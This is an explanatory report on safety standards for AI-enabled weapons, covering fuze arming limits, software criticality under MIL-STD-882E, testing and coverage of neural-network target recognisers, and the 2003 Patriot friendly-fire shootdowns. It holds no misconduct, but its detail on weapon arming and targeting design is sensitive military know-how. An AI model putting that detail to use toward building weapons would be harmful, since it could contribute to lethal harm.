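# Design standards for AI-enabled weapons

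## What a weapon design standard checks, and what a learned component changes

A weapon design standard sets out what a weapon or one of its parts must do, what it must never do, and what evidence its makers must produce before armed forces may use it. Governments, alliances and industry bodies write such standards for explosives, fuzes, aircraft, software and much else. Most are based on the assumption that one engineer can write down what each part has to do and another can check that it does.

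That assumption is harder to apply to a learned component, which is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon system in which a learned component affects how the system detects, identifies, selects or engages targets, or how it steers the weapon.

### From hazard to test

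A hazard is a condition that could lead to death, injury or damage. For a munition that soldiers launch from a tube, one hazard is the warhead arming while still close to the crew. To control it, engineers write a requirement, a checkable statement of what a part must do, such as "The program shall permit arming only after launch, and only at 100 metres or more from the launcher." A programmer then turns the requirement into code.

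```
permit_arming = false
if launched and distance >= 100:
    permit_arming = true
```

Verification means checking the program against its written requirement. A tester enters "launched, 150 metres" and expects permission, then enters "launched, 50 metres" and expects a refusal. Validation means checking that the requirement, and the system built to it, suit the real task. If the warhead throws fragments 150 metres, the program passes every test but still endangers the crew, because the distance in the requirement is too short.

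Traceability is a documented two-way link between each requirement and the design, code and tests that satisfy it. A reviewer can follow the links forward to find requirements that nobody implemented, and backward to find code that no requirement calls for, such as a leftover workshop mode that permits arming on the bench. If a requirement changes, for example if the safe distance rises to 200 metres, the links also show the reviewer the one line of code and the few tests that need attention.

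Structural coverage measures how much of the code or its decision logic the tests have exercised. The single test "launched, 150 metres" runs all three lines, which gives 100% statement coverage. Adding "not launched, 50 metres" tests both outcomes of the decision. But both tests would also pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", which would permit arming 50 metres from the crew. Many safety standards therefore call for modified condition/decision coverage. *EQ-Robin* (2025) describes its strict form, in which each condition needs a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and produce opposite results. For this program, the tester must run "launched, 150 metres" against "not launched, 150 metres", and again against "launched, 50 metres". Either pair would expose the mistaken "or". Measuring coverage reveals logic that no test has exercised, but full coverage does not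 prove a program correct.

### The fuze standard

MIL-STD-1316, the US military standard for fuze safety, applies this kind of thinking to a physical device. A fuze keeps a warhead from exploding during storage, transport and launch, and sets it off at the target. In a common design, a barrier separates a sensitive detonator from the main explosive until the munition is well clear of its crew. Redington, a US Army fuze engineer, notes in the briefing *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024) that fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and that warheads were prone to exploding accidentally.

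The best-known limit in *MIL-STD-1316E* is "one failure to prevent arming or functioning" in one million fuzes, where "functioning" means firing. This limit applies until someone intentionally starts the arming sequence, after which the limits on arming are looser. Redington gives the same figures for revision F, issued in 2017, and a catalogue entry for *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) lists that revision as current.

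| Phase | Highest rate of unwanted arming | Highest rate of unwanted firing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the arming sequence starts | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the munition leaves its tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then until safe separation from the crew | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Designers don't demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million by trials alone, because at 95% confidence that would take about three million trials without a failure. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999), a US Navy report, describes an alternative. The designer builds two safety features, each able to block arming by itself, and shows that each fails no more than once in 1,000 opportunities, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure per feature. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined rate of one in a million.

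The multiplication holds only if the features fail independently. If a stray voltage defeats both once in 10,000 opportunities, the combined failure rate is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, however good each feature is on its own. Fowler gives the example of a circuit that receives three supposedly separate signals (missile power, intent to launch, first manoeuvre) as plain direct-current voltages. A single stray 28-volt signal can imitate all three. The two features must therefore respond to different physical environments, and at least one must respond to something that happens only after the launch has begun.

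Launch acceleration is a good arming signal because little else in a missile's life resembles it. Fowler reports that the Navy had placed more than 175,000 devices of one acceleration-armed family in service since 1957 without a safety failure. If each device counts as one trial, that record alone supports only a failure rate below about one in 58,000, at 95% confidence. As Redington puts it, "safety cannot be inspected in", so any claim of a lower rate must also rest on the design argument.

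Engineers assemble the argument in a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of individual faults. If a failure requires two faults, with probabilities A and B, its probability is A × B; if either fault is enough, it is A + B − (A × B). Following guidance from the Army's fuze safety board, Redington assigns software and microprocessor logic a failure probability of around 100%. The design must then be safe even if the software always does the wrong thing, relying on locks between the software and the explosive that have a combined failure rate of one in a million.

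A neural network could enter the tree in the same way, and that would be a sound way to handle it for the hazards in the table. But the calculation stops once friendly forces no longer need protection from the munition, and Fowler notes that the standard normally does not apply to the target-detecting function at all. A fuze therefore meets the standard even if the munition flies clear of its crew, arms on schedule and destroys a school bus. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012), a briefing on the then-planned revision F, would further separate arming from target detection. It calls for logic used only for arming and for safety features isolated from the munition's other processes. Any software that designers cannot isolate counts as part of the fuze and must meet the fuze standard.

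### Why software needs a different argument

Faults such as corroded springs and stuck switches vary from one unit to the next, so a manufacturer can test a sample from a production lot and estimate how the rest will behave. Sampling copies of a program does not provide a similar estimate, because every copy returns the same answer when given the same input in the same state.

According to researchers from the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, and the French institute IRSN, logic does not degrade as hardware does but fails when some combination of inputs and internal conditions triggers a fault that was already there. Engineers call such faults systematic. Counting failures in a test therefore gives information only about inputs like those tested.

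Software standards rely heavily on how people develop and check a program. MIL-STD-882E, the US system safety standard, sets a "level of rigor" that requires more analysis and testing as the software's control over a hazard and the severity of that hazard increase. DO-178C, the civil aviation software standard, also requires more evidence when the consequences of failure are worse. Both depend on requirements that people can write, trace and test.

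### How a learned component is made

The worked examples use an invented loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives onto its target. It carries a camera and a neural network with a few million adjustable numbers, called weights. The network scores each vehicle in view, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as "armoured vehicle".

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, describe the general construction. A network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. A typical neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. In symbols, with inputs x, weights w and a constant b:

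output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The first layers tend to pick up edges and colours. Later ones combine these into larger features such as wheels or headlights.

An algorithm called gradient descent, rather than an engineer, sets the network's weights. Engineers collect images, label each one and choose a cost function, which measures how far the network's scores are from the labels. Gradient descent then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the cost, and makes those changes. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of images.

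One training step is simple enough to work out by hand for a network with a single neuron, two weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and no constant. A picture of a tank yields the inputs 1 and 2, so the score is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1. The label is 1, so the score is 0.9 too low. With squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.05, each weight rises by 0.05 × 2 × 0.9 times its input, which makes the new weights 0.59 and −0.02. The same picture now scores 0.55, which passes the threshold.

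No engineer chose 0.59, and it has no meaning apart from the other weight. Pei and colleagues observe that developers influence a network's rules only indirectly, through the training data, features and architecture, and that even the developers mostly don't know what the rules are.

### Where the chain breaks

An engineer would struggle to write a requirement that defines "armoured vehicle". Tracks are not a reliable test, because bulldozers have tracks and many armoured vehicles have wheels. Requiring a turret would exclude many troop carriers. A burnt-out hulk has the right shape but is no longer worth attacking, while an armoured ambulance may look much like a fighting vehicle yet be protected by the law of war. The engineer would also have to translate every distinction into pixel values for all angles and ranges, including for vehicles in fog or under netting.

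The engineer can instead specify a performance figure, for instance that the network must find 95 of every 100 armoured vehicles. This is testable once someone decides which vehicles to include and under what conditions they are seen. That requires an operational design domain, a statement of the terrain, weather, sensors, targets and opposition in which the system is meant to work, and a set of images to represent it. In practice the images define much of the requirement, and a reviewer cannot check a million photographs for omissions as they would a sentence. If the images all show dry fields and the unit fights in snow, the munition encounters a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop the model and the data it receives in use.

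American policy reflects the difficulty of setting testable requirements for AI. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, makes one senior official responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements." It assigns another office to issue guidance on what requirements and testability should mean for the AI elements, in connection with the department's ethical principles for AI.

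Traceability is also harder to establish for a learned component. In a small hand-written program, a reviewer can trace any line to the requirement it serves. A reviewer can't do this for a single weight in the example munition's network, because each weight plays a part in recognising tanks, rejecting tractors and everything else the network does. Engineers can still document the path from a requirement to a set of images, from the images to a training run, and from the run to a file of weights, but they can't extend it to the individual weights in the file. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) identifies a related mismatch in civil aviation, between the iterative, data-driven way people build such models and the phase-by-phase documentation that DO-178C prescribes.

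Coverage fails in an odder way, because it becomes far too easy to achieve. Stripped down, the program that runs the network looks like this:

```
for each layer:
    x = max(0, weights[layer] * x + constants[layer])
if x >= 0.5:
    report "armoured vehicle"
```

Any image makes the computer run the whole loop, even a black frame from a camera with its lens cap on. Two images, one scoring above 0.5 and one below, satisfy modified condition/decision coverage for the only decision about targets. Everything that distinguishes a tank from a tractor is in the weights, which the coverage tool treats as data. In most of the systems Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

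Their remedy was neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output passes a threshold at least once during testing. Their tool found thousands of errors by searching for inputs that activated new neurons and made similar networks give different outputs. In one case, a driving network steered correctly on one image but into a guardrail on a slightly darker copy.

Showing that testing has gone far enough is harder, and the evidence there is poor. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites early experiments that found no significant correlation between measures of how many neurons the tests activate and a network's performance or its robustness to attack. It also argues, more fundamentally, that test images that activate most of the neurons may share the biases of the training images and omit the same features.

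Later coverage measures also have problems. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined a leading measure based on how widely neuron outputs vary. They argue that coverage should never fall when someone adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop. The measure has none of these properties. For example, if two tests drive a neuron to +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's inventors tried to fix this by counting a test only when it raises the total, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues saw coverage fall by up to 10.42% from reordering alone. They accept that the measure can still guide a search for new test inputs.

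In a hand-written program, traceability shows which tests a revision affects. It does not do this for a learned component, as the single neuron from the training example shows. Before the training step, a tractor with inputs 1 and 0.5 scored 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the neuron correctly rejected it. With the new weights, the tractor scores 0.58 and is wrongly classified as a target, even though the training step was correcting an error on a tank and used no tractor data.

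Large networks show the same effect. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to compare an older image classifier with updated versions that had also learned new categories. In one comparison, 9.15% of the test images from the old categories went from right to wrong. In another, the update reduced the error rate on the old categories from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the images still went from right to wrong, while about 9.4% went from wrong to right. The paper's own training method cut the 9.15% to about 6%. That is a useful reduction, but the effect of an update is still far less local and predictable than that of editing one line of code.

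A retrained network therefore needs testing as a whole. US policy similarly requires a weapon to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Whether a weapon contains a learned component and whether it is autonomous are separate questions. The Congressional Research Service points out that the American definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is.

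Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which let a person step in and stop an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may use automation to find, track and rank potential targets, or to home in on a selected target.

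The example munition can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how the operator uses it. If the operator marks one vehicle on a screen and the munition follows it down, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator draws a box on a map and sends the munition to attack any armoured vehicle inside, the weapon is autonomous, even though the camera, the network and the warhead are the same. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) treats "any armored vehicle" as probably too broad for a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive's glossary is firmer, since it excludes a general class of targets, and even a particular model of tank, from the meaning of "specific target group".

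A Just Security article describes a harder case, in which a drone swarm is launched against a particular tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. According to the article, it is unclear whether the drones are then allowed to hunt for the individual tanks. The article appeared in July 2026, after a presidential memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

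A weapon can be autonomous without having a learned component. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and attacks radar emitters, and is arguably autonomous under the American definition, according to Just Security. It needs no trained network because engineers can describe a radar signal by written values such as frequency and pulse rate. A weapon can also have a learned component without being autonomous. The example munition's network draws boxes around vehicles, and a person chooses among them. Some weapons reportedly combine autonomy and learning. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator.

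Any of these weapons can cause an unintended engagement, the harm that the directive aims to limit. The term means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The Department of Defense asks designers to reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still meets its mission objectives. The directive gives no figure for a weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle, whereas the acceptable level for a fuze that arms too early is one in a million.

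## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, a US Army air and missile defence system, is a useful baseline for unintended engagements because people wrote its targeting rules by hand. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three aircrew died in the two shootdowns.

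A Patriot crew watches tracks from a control station. Tracks are the computer's running estimates of each object's position and course. The computer classifies each track by written criteria. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode fits the American definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

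In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, in crowded airspace. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Pentagon, compared Patriot's nine engagements of enemy missiles with some 41,000 coalition sorties. The two friendly aircraft Patriot shot down amount to about one per 20,500 sorties, but they were 18% of its eleven engagements. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, a weapon can identify almost every object correctly and still fire at the wrong target in nearly one of five engagements.

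### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado shot down on 23 March. At 02:48 local time, the aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment challenged the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which should have replied automatically but did not. The track met all the classification criteria, the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they launched. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

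The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found the rules of engagement too weak to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that had been mistaken for a missile.

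An IFF reply would have prevented the classification. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, which is encrypted, was working, but the battery lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had passed a Mode 4 check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the flight. The most likely explanation was a type of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The crew therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The board concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure could have disabled both modes.

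The lack of an IFF reply was also weaker confirmation than it may have seemed. The computer already used it as one sign of a hostile missile, so it gave the crew no independent reason to believe the label.

The board thought that a better picture of the wider airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

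Accounts conflict on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different things, such as the time available and the time the crew used. According to the board, waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on spotting false alarms. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures.

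### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. They left Patriot units in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire. According to Hawley, this workaround created the conditions for the second accident. On 2 April the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor's own seeker, which guides it near the end of its flight, locked onto the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

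US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery, nearer the front, then made the same error. Each report made the operators more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

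The two accounts disagree about whether anyone at headquarters meant to fire. If Central Command's account is right, the operators gave too much weight to agreement between similar systems. A second battery, like a second safety feature in a fuze, adds little protection if the same conditions can make both fail.

### What checking the code would have caught

Verification would have caught few of the known faults.

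| Fault | Where it lay | Would verification have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile criteria broad enough to include a Tornado | Requirements | No, the track met the criteria as written |
| False missile track from interference | Tracking software or its requirements | Perhaps, if the requirements covered such interference |
| Transponder failure without a cockpit warning | Aircraft equipment | Perhaps, if a requirement demanded a warning for every failure |
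| Missing Mode 1 codes and network link | Preparation in the field | No |
| Launchers that fired as soon as they were "ready" | Operating modes and the crew's role | No, automatic mode worked as designed |

Most of these are validation failures, because the system did not suit the task in Iraq. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft.

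The Army had evidence of the problem before the war. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, but that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and training did not cover it. Developers assumed that operators would compensate, and nobody tested whether they could.

### The repairs, and why a written rule is easier to change

After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another mistaken launch less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles during the war, so crews never had to intercept one under this restriction.

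More lasting changes followed. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links for battalion headquarters and software that better identifies, classifies and correlates tracks. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command called for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning whenever a Tornado's IFF failed. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a Patriot setting called Weapon Safe, which replaced the practice of leaving launchers on standby and requires an operator's explicit consent to each engagement.

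Hawley reported that friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" in a later test of software meant to correct the wartime problems. The crews were poorly trained, so the test can't show how much the software was still at fault.

The written criteria did at least let the British board identify a specific fault. Patriot's real criteria are not public, but an invented rule shows the advantage, with speed in metres per second and dive angle in degrees:

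```
if speed > 250 and dive_angle > 5 and no_iff_reply:
    report "anti-radiation missile"
```

A jet descending at 260 metres per second and 6 degrees, with a dead transponder, meets all three conditions. An investigator can see why, and an engineer can raise the minimum dive angle to 20 degrees. The change affects only tracks with dive angles above 5 and up to 20 degrees. The new rule would miss a missile diving at those angles, so engineers can then check whether any real missile does.

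With a neural network trained on radar tracks, the investigator could replay the jet's track and reproduce the error, but would find no line of code that sets a minimum dive angle. Adding similar tracks to the training data might correct the mistake, but could also change the scores of unrelated tracks, as the tractor example showed. Engineers could instead add a written rule outside the network, such as one that blocks the missile label below a certain dive angle. They could read and change this rule, but could write such rules only for errors they had already thought of.

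### The operator as a safeguard

Hawley blames the crews' errors largely on automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on automated systems that leads people to monitor them poorly and accept their recommendations uncritically. He traces this bias to earlier decisions about design, training and staffing.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation that helps explain what Patriot crews had to do. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, the operator has a limited time to veto it. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes correspond roughly to these two levels. If the operator doesn't respond because they are distracted or unsure, the missile launches at level 6 but not at level 5.

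Watching an automated system is also difficult in itself. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Long periods of correct operation encourage complacency, and people who watch a system take longer to notice a fault and step in than people who control it. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

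His evidence on Patriot comes from investigation documents, interviews, observation of crews, and earlier research on automation. It explains well how these accidents happened, but it can't measure how often operators catch errors, because investigators rarely examine cases in which a crew correctly held fire.

Similar problems contributed to a US Navy accident in December 2024, when the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea after its crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles. One crew ejected before the missile reached their jet, and the other missile narrowly missed the second jet. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF system was not working and the sailors on duty did not know it. The ship had also repeatedly lost its connection to Link 16, a data network for sharing aircraft positions.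 Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation, because sailors can't discount an identification system if they don't know it has failed. But Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, and blamed the captain most heavily for firing despite the other information available. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the ship class's combat system and similar systems, and the IFF fault turned out to affect more than cruisers.

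Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service, so reviewers should examine them before the military awards a contract. The Patriot case partly supports this, since developers had to modify a fielded system to add Weapon Safe. But during the war, the Air Force changed who could authorise a launch, so at least some conditions can still change after a system enters service.

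Operators prevent errors when they have time and independent information. The British board thought that either a delay or a wider air picture would probably have helped the Tornado. Hawley points to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as places where people keep complex operations highly reliable, but he accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who must approve every shot. An operator's value as a safeguard therefore depends on the engagement, and a standard should require evidence of that value before a design can rely on it.

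### What a standard should require

MIL-STD-882E requires less rigor for software that has less control over a hazard, which gives designers a reason to credit the operator with some of that control. An operator's presence alone does not justify the reduction. According to Hawley, the rules for systems like Patriot required "positive human control" without clearly defining it, and officials sometimes treated a "warm body" at the controls as sufficient.

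The interface should give the operator information that does not depend on the computer's classification. For the example munition, a box on the screen marked "armoured vehicle, 0.93" only repeats the network's classification. A clear image lets the operator judge the vehicle's shape, and a report from nearby troops is not affected by the camera's faults. If the image is too small to distinguish a tank from a tractor and there is no other source, the operator can do little except accept the label.

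The operator also needs to know what the system is doing and which parts have failed. The human-factors standard in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* requires automation to report when it fails or degrades, warn users who select potentially unsafe modes, and allow manual override. A failure warning could have helped the *Gettysburg*'s crew. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, a warning that "ready" would release a missile could have stopped the launch.

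Where time permits, the weapon should hold fire until the operator consents. Designers should measure how long trained crews need to check a target, including when several tracks appear at once. If an attack leaves less time than that, designers should not count the operator as a safeguard in the safety calculation.

Testers should measure how often operators catch the computer's mistakes. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, said in 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators loaded with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. If a weapon proposes a wrong target once in every 1,000 tracks and operators reject nine out of ten wrong proposals, the rate of wrong engagements falls to one in 10,000. To support that nine-in-ten figure at 95% confidence, a test needs 29 independent staged errors, and operators must reject every one.

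Those errors also need to be rare and unexpected, because a crew that expects a trick every few minutes will be more alert than one at the end of a quiet month. The test must include real threats, since an operator who rejects everything would catch every staged error but let every missile through.

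## The US system safety standard applied to a neural network

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, covers hazards in military systems from design to disposal. The department amended it in September 2023 with a short update, Change 1.

Unlike the fuze standard, MIL-STD-882E applies to a weapon's choice of target. It defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury, damage or environmental harm, so a munition mistakenly attacking a school bus would be a mishap.

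### From severity to a list of tasks

Engineers first ask how much harm a hazard could cause. Any one result in a row puts the hazard in that row's category. The standard also sets levels for environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put three or more people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
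| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

For hardware, engineers then estimate how likely the mishap is and look up the risk level in a matrix. On the standard's example scale, the risk of a catastrophic mishap is High if its probability is at least one in 1,000, Serious if it is lower but at least one in a million, and Medium below one in a million.

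Engineers assess software differently because, according to the standard, they cannot base a software function's failure probability on historical data. Instead, they assign the function to one of five control categories based on how much control it has over the hazard. Category and severity together give a "software criticality index", which determines the level of rigor. The table shows the result for a mishap that could kill someone.

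| Control category | What the software does | Index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no possibility of planned, safe intervention | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | Same as above |
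| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent safeguards | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who does not have to act to avoid a mishap | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
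| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazards and provides no safety information | 5 | None |

The first two categories have names similar to terms in Directive 3000.09, but they describe a software function, not a whole weapon. An index of 1 means that the function needs the most scrutiny, not that the design is unacceptable.

If a programme leaves index 1 tasks unfinished, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High; for index 2 tasks, it must record it as Serious. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal request to accept the risk, and a representative of the weapon's users must agree to any acceptance. The standard therefore allows a component that nobody can fully analyse, provided someone takes responsibility for the risk.

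The standard describes each set of tasks in one sentence and refers engineers to the Joint *Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* for more. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) turns the standard and the handbook into steps that a programme can write into a contract.

### The example munition as selector and as adviser

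Suppose the operator draws a box on a map and the example munition's network selects any armoured vehicle inside it. The hazard is an attack on the wrong vehicle, which could kill people, so the severity is catastrophic. If nobody can intervene after launch, the network is in category 1 and receives an index of 1.

Designers might add a video link and an abort button. If the operator has time to notice a mistake and the button works independently of the network, the function could move to category 2. The button would make the weapon safer, but the function's index would still be 1, so all the same analysis would be required.

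A network that only draws boxes around vehicles, leaving the operator to choose one and authorise the attack, falls under category 3 rather than category 4. Category 4 covers only "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps, and does not fit a case where the operator must reject a wrong suggestion to prevent a death. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), a paper from two US Navy weapons centres, also treats category 3 as the lowest level of control that such a function can be assigned when the hazard is catastrophic.

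For software that informs critical decisions, category 3 requires several redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition, so an operator alone is not enough. If the operator has little information besides the network's label, the function fits category 2 better and keeps an index of 1. Independent information about the target and a separate program that blocks attacks outside the authorised area would strengthen the case for category 3, though the area check would not prevent an attack on an ambulance inside the area.

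If reviewers accept category 3, the index becomes 2 and the code analysis is no longer mandatory. The other four tasks remain.

The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities also recommend setting the software's failure probability to one in a fault tree to see how much the rest of the design depends on the software. If the network always proposes the wrong vehicle and the operator rejects nine out of ten proposals, one proposal in ten still leads to a wrong attack, which is a High risk. For that rate to fall below one in 1,000 under the same assumption, the operator and the other safeguards together would have to miss fewer than one error in 1,000.

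Fuze designers make the same assumption and rely on physical locks, but these locks cannot distinguish a tank from a bus. The example munition's designers have to rely partly on the network's accuracy, so they need evidence of it.

The standard also ranks ways of reducing risk. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by changing the design, adding engineered safety features, providing warnings, and finally using procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, it advises against relying on procedures and training alone. A switch that requires the operator's consent is an engineered feature, but the operator's ability to recognise a wrong target depends heavily on training.

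### The required tasks on a trained network

**Reviewing the requirements is possible in altered form.** For ordinary software, reviewers mark each requirement that contributes to a hazard or helps control one, then trace it to the hazard and the design. They can still do this for some of the munition's requirements, such as "The munition shall not dive outside the authorised area." For the requirement to recognise vehicles, reviewers also have to examine the images that define it, for example to see whether they include armoured ambulances.

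Architecture analysis is mostly possible for a neural network. Reviewers can establish which sensors feed the network, what its output can trigger and whether the abort command bypasses it. They can also decide where the system should detect faults. But conventional fault detection looks for problems such as missing data or a stalled processor. If the network wrongly gives a bus a score of 0.93 as a target, every part may be working normally, so these checks would find no fault.

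Design review is possible for a neural network, but in an altered form. In a hand-written program, the detailed design sets out the logic that the code will follow. The nearest equivalents for a network are the type of model, the number of layers, the cost function, the score threshold and the training data. Reviewers can find mistakes in these choices, such as a cost function that penalizes missing a tank and attacking a bus equally, but they can't tell from the choices how the finished network will classify a particular picture.

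Nagy and Sivapragasam ask what architecture, design and code analysis mean for such a system. They list this as an open question for the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the Navy office that reviews weapon safety.

Code review is possible for the short program that runs the network, but not for the weights. Several of the joint services guide's questions for reviewers of index 1 software apply to this program, including whether corrupted data could cause a wrong decision and whether parallel processes could interfere with each other. Reviewers can also check that the weights file has not changed since testing.

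Other questions on the list are whether the programmer coded the intended function correctly and whether the code contains any unintended function. For the recogniser, both answers depend on the weights, which reviewers can't interpret. The standard defines software to include data as well as instructions, so a contractor would struggle to argue that the weights are outside the review.

Nagy and Sivapragasam note that some models could in theory be tested on every possible input, but that this would take too long even for small systems. A 100-by-100-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

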